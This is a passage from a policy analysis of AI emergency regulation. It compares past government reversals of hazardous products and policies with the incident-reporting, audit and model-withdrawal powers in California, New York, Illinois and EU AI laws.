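### Would ready-made plans have improved the earlier reversals?

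| Case | What was ready | What a better plan could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| RotaShield, 1999 | A named hazard, a known background rate and a reporting system | Little in the United States, but much for children in poor countries |
| German reactors, 2011 | The phase-out law of 2002 | Returning to that law would have avoided much of the compensation |
| Japanese reactors, 2011 | No independent regulator and no agreed test for restarting | Reactors on safer sites could have restarted years earlier |
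| HPV vaccine, Japan, 2013 | No national register and no condition for ending the suspension | The suspension would probably have been much shorter |
| GM crops, EU, 1999 | No legal power to suspend all approvals | Ministers could have declared a halt openly, with fixed conditions for ending it |
| Asbestos, Britain, 1982 | An inquiry's recommendations from 1979 | Little, because most of the deadly exposure had already happened |
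| Framework knitters, 1812 | A complete bill | Nothing, because the House of Lords opposed regulating the trade at all |

Plans would have helped most where a government acted in a hurry and then couldn't find a way to reverse its decision. In Japan, the reactor halt and the HPV suspension could both have been defended as short pauses, and both did most of their harm by lasting too long. The most useful part of a plan for AI may therefore be the conditions for ending a restriction, but the Chatham House researchers say less about ending one than about starting one.

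A plan also needs a government willing to use it. Merkel's government had a workable law from 2002 but wrote a worse one. The knitters' bill shows that a good draft doesn't help if legislators reject its purpose.

An automatic trigger based on deaths would have come decades too late for asbestos. Anthropic's draft bill requires "imminent" danger, so it would have the same problem with any AI harm that builds up slowly. Triggers for such harms would have to depend on something measurable early, such as what a model can do in tests or how many essential services rely on it.

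Courts also have to act quickly to limit emergency powers. A German court ruled the order to close the Biblis reactors unlawful two years after it was issued, but by then parliament had already shut the plant for good. An American judge blocked cuts to the childhood vaccine schedule in ten weeks, which left time to undo them. Even ten weeks is a long wait for an AI model that millions of people use, so a law on emergency powers should give judges a deadline.

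Finally, a plan written for one crisis may be a poor fit for the next, a complaint Romano makes about American financial laws. Dividing a treaty into separate parts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because politicians under pressure may adopt every part.

### What the current laws let governments do

American state laws mainly give officials information, while the EU's AI Act also lets them restrict a model.

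| Law | Main tools for officials | Review or expiry |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; fines | A state agency must recommend updates to key definitions every year from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; fines | A new oversight office must report every year |
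| Illinois, SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Independent audits of large developers every year from 2028 | The audits examine developers rather than the law |
| EU AI Act, in force in stages since August 2024 | Tests of models; restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines | The Commission can update technical thresholds itself and must review the whole act by August 2029, then every four years |

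California's and New York's laws don't let officials stop a developer from releasing a model. If a developer reported that its model was helping someone plan an attack, the state could investigate and later seek a fine, but it would have to rely on other laws or on the company's cooperation to get the model switched off. The Illinois audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first of their kind in any state, should reveal whether companies follow their own safety plans, but they will do little in an emergency.

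Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model in the EU market or withdraw it, and to fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond first, but the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. This balances speed and fairness better than the June order in the United States did. The Commission's reach is limited, though, because most leading developers train their models in America, and it can't stop them from training there.

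The EU's law is also the easiest of the four to update. Its rules for the riskiest models apply above 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can change that figure without a new statute. California's threshold is ten times as high, and only the legislature can change it. The California, New York and EU laws have no expiry dates, so a provision that proves useless will stay in force until someone repeals it.

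The state laws may not last in their present form. Trump has issued an executive order to override state AI rules, and Anthropic's draft bill would have replaced some of those rules with a federal law. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs quoted by Stanton, expects Trump to veto whatever they pass, and they would need Republican votes to override a veto.
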